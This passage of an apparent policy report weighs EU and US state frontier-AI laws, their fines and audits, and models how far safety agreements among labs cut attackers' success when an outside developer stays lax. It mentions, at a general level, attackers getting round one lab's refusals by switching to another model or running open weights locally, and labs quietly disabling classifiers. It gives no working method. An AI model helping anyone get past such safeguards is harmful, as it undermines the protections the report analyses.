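Europe's penalties for AI developers are substantial. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

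### Whether US state laws set a minimum

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law covering large frontier developers. The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes New York's law, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's audits.

| Law | Main requirements | Regular outside audits | Minimum level of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
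| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | No | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | No | None |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Every year from 2028 | None |

None of these laws requires a model to refuse anything, but a company in California could be fined for breaking its own framework if it promised strong biological classifiers and then quietly switched them off. It could lawfully relax the classifiers after changing the framework and publishing the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The justification could be that its competitors have weaker safeguards. Illinois's audits will make it harder to breach a framework secretly, but a company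 with weak rules will pass if the auditors check only whether it follows them.

A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have set a minimum standard by forbidding developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" is vague, and a lab with equally capable rivals would surely have argued that its own model added little risk, but a court could at least have rejected that argument. The state later amended the law to follow California's approach.

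The fines are also small. California and New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. If the authorities catch 40% of violations, the expected fine for a first violation is at most $400,000, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Bad publicity and private lawsuits may deter companies more.

Congress could replace these laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a federal bill that would require pre-release safety reports, accident reports and audits by licensed organisations, with penalties of $1 million per violation. Those provisions would also cover disclosure and checking, and they would apply nationwide, but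 they would not ensure that when one lab refuses a request, the others do too.

### Developers outside the agreement

No agreement or law is likely to cover every capable model. Suppose A and B sign an agreement and become strict, while a third developer, C, stays out and remains lax. The table uses the earlier formula, with 70% of attackers willing to try every model. The agreement's effect depends on how capable C's model is.

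| How often C's help is good enough | Attackers helped before the agreement | Attackers helped after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 96.9% | 75.3% | 21.6 points |
| Half the time | 92.1% | 45.3% | 46.8 |
| Never | 87.3% | 15.3% | 72.0 |

The fall is also 46.8 points if C's model is fully capable but half of the people who would otherwise switch to it never try it, perhaps because they don't know about it or can't get an account. An agreement can therefore be worthwhile without including everyone, but it achieves much less if an outsider's model is both as good as the members' and easy to find.

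Partial coverage also makes cheating more tempting. If each lab loses 20 points by being strict, as in the earlier game, no lab has a reason to leave an agreement that all three have signed. If C is outside and equally capable, A's defection adds only 13.0 points, less than the 20 A loses by being strict, so A would rather cheat even though both members are slightly better off with the agreement than without it. An agreement among some of the labs may therefore need auditors and fines that an agreement among all of them could do without. If C's help were good enough only half the time, A's defection would add 35.7 points and A would no longer want to cheat.

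Chinese labs are the most important outsiders, and their place in the table depends on the task. In AISI's July tests, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the simulated 32-step network attack far less often than the best US models. For attacks that difficult, an agreement among US labs would have produced results close to those in the bottom row. But open-weight models have recently been catching up within a year, so for any particular ability the agreement only delays the move to the top row.

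US labs can lengthen that delay by telling each other about suspicious accounts and blocking them together, so that a developer such as Zhipu can't get round one lab's safeguards by copying another lab's model. The Banks–Schiff bill would protect this sharing, which raises fewer antitrust problems than a joint slowdown because it doesn't restrict what ordinary customers can buy.

Laws can also bind companies that would never sign an agreement. A Chinese developer that offers its model in the EU has to follow the AI Act, and a government could require cloud companies that host open-weight models to run classifiers on them and monitor users. People could still avoid these safeguards by running a downloaded model on their own machines, but many of those who now switch models by opening another account wouldn't manage to do that.
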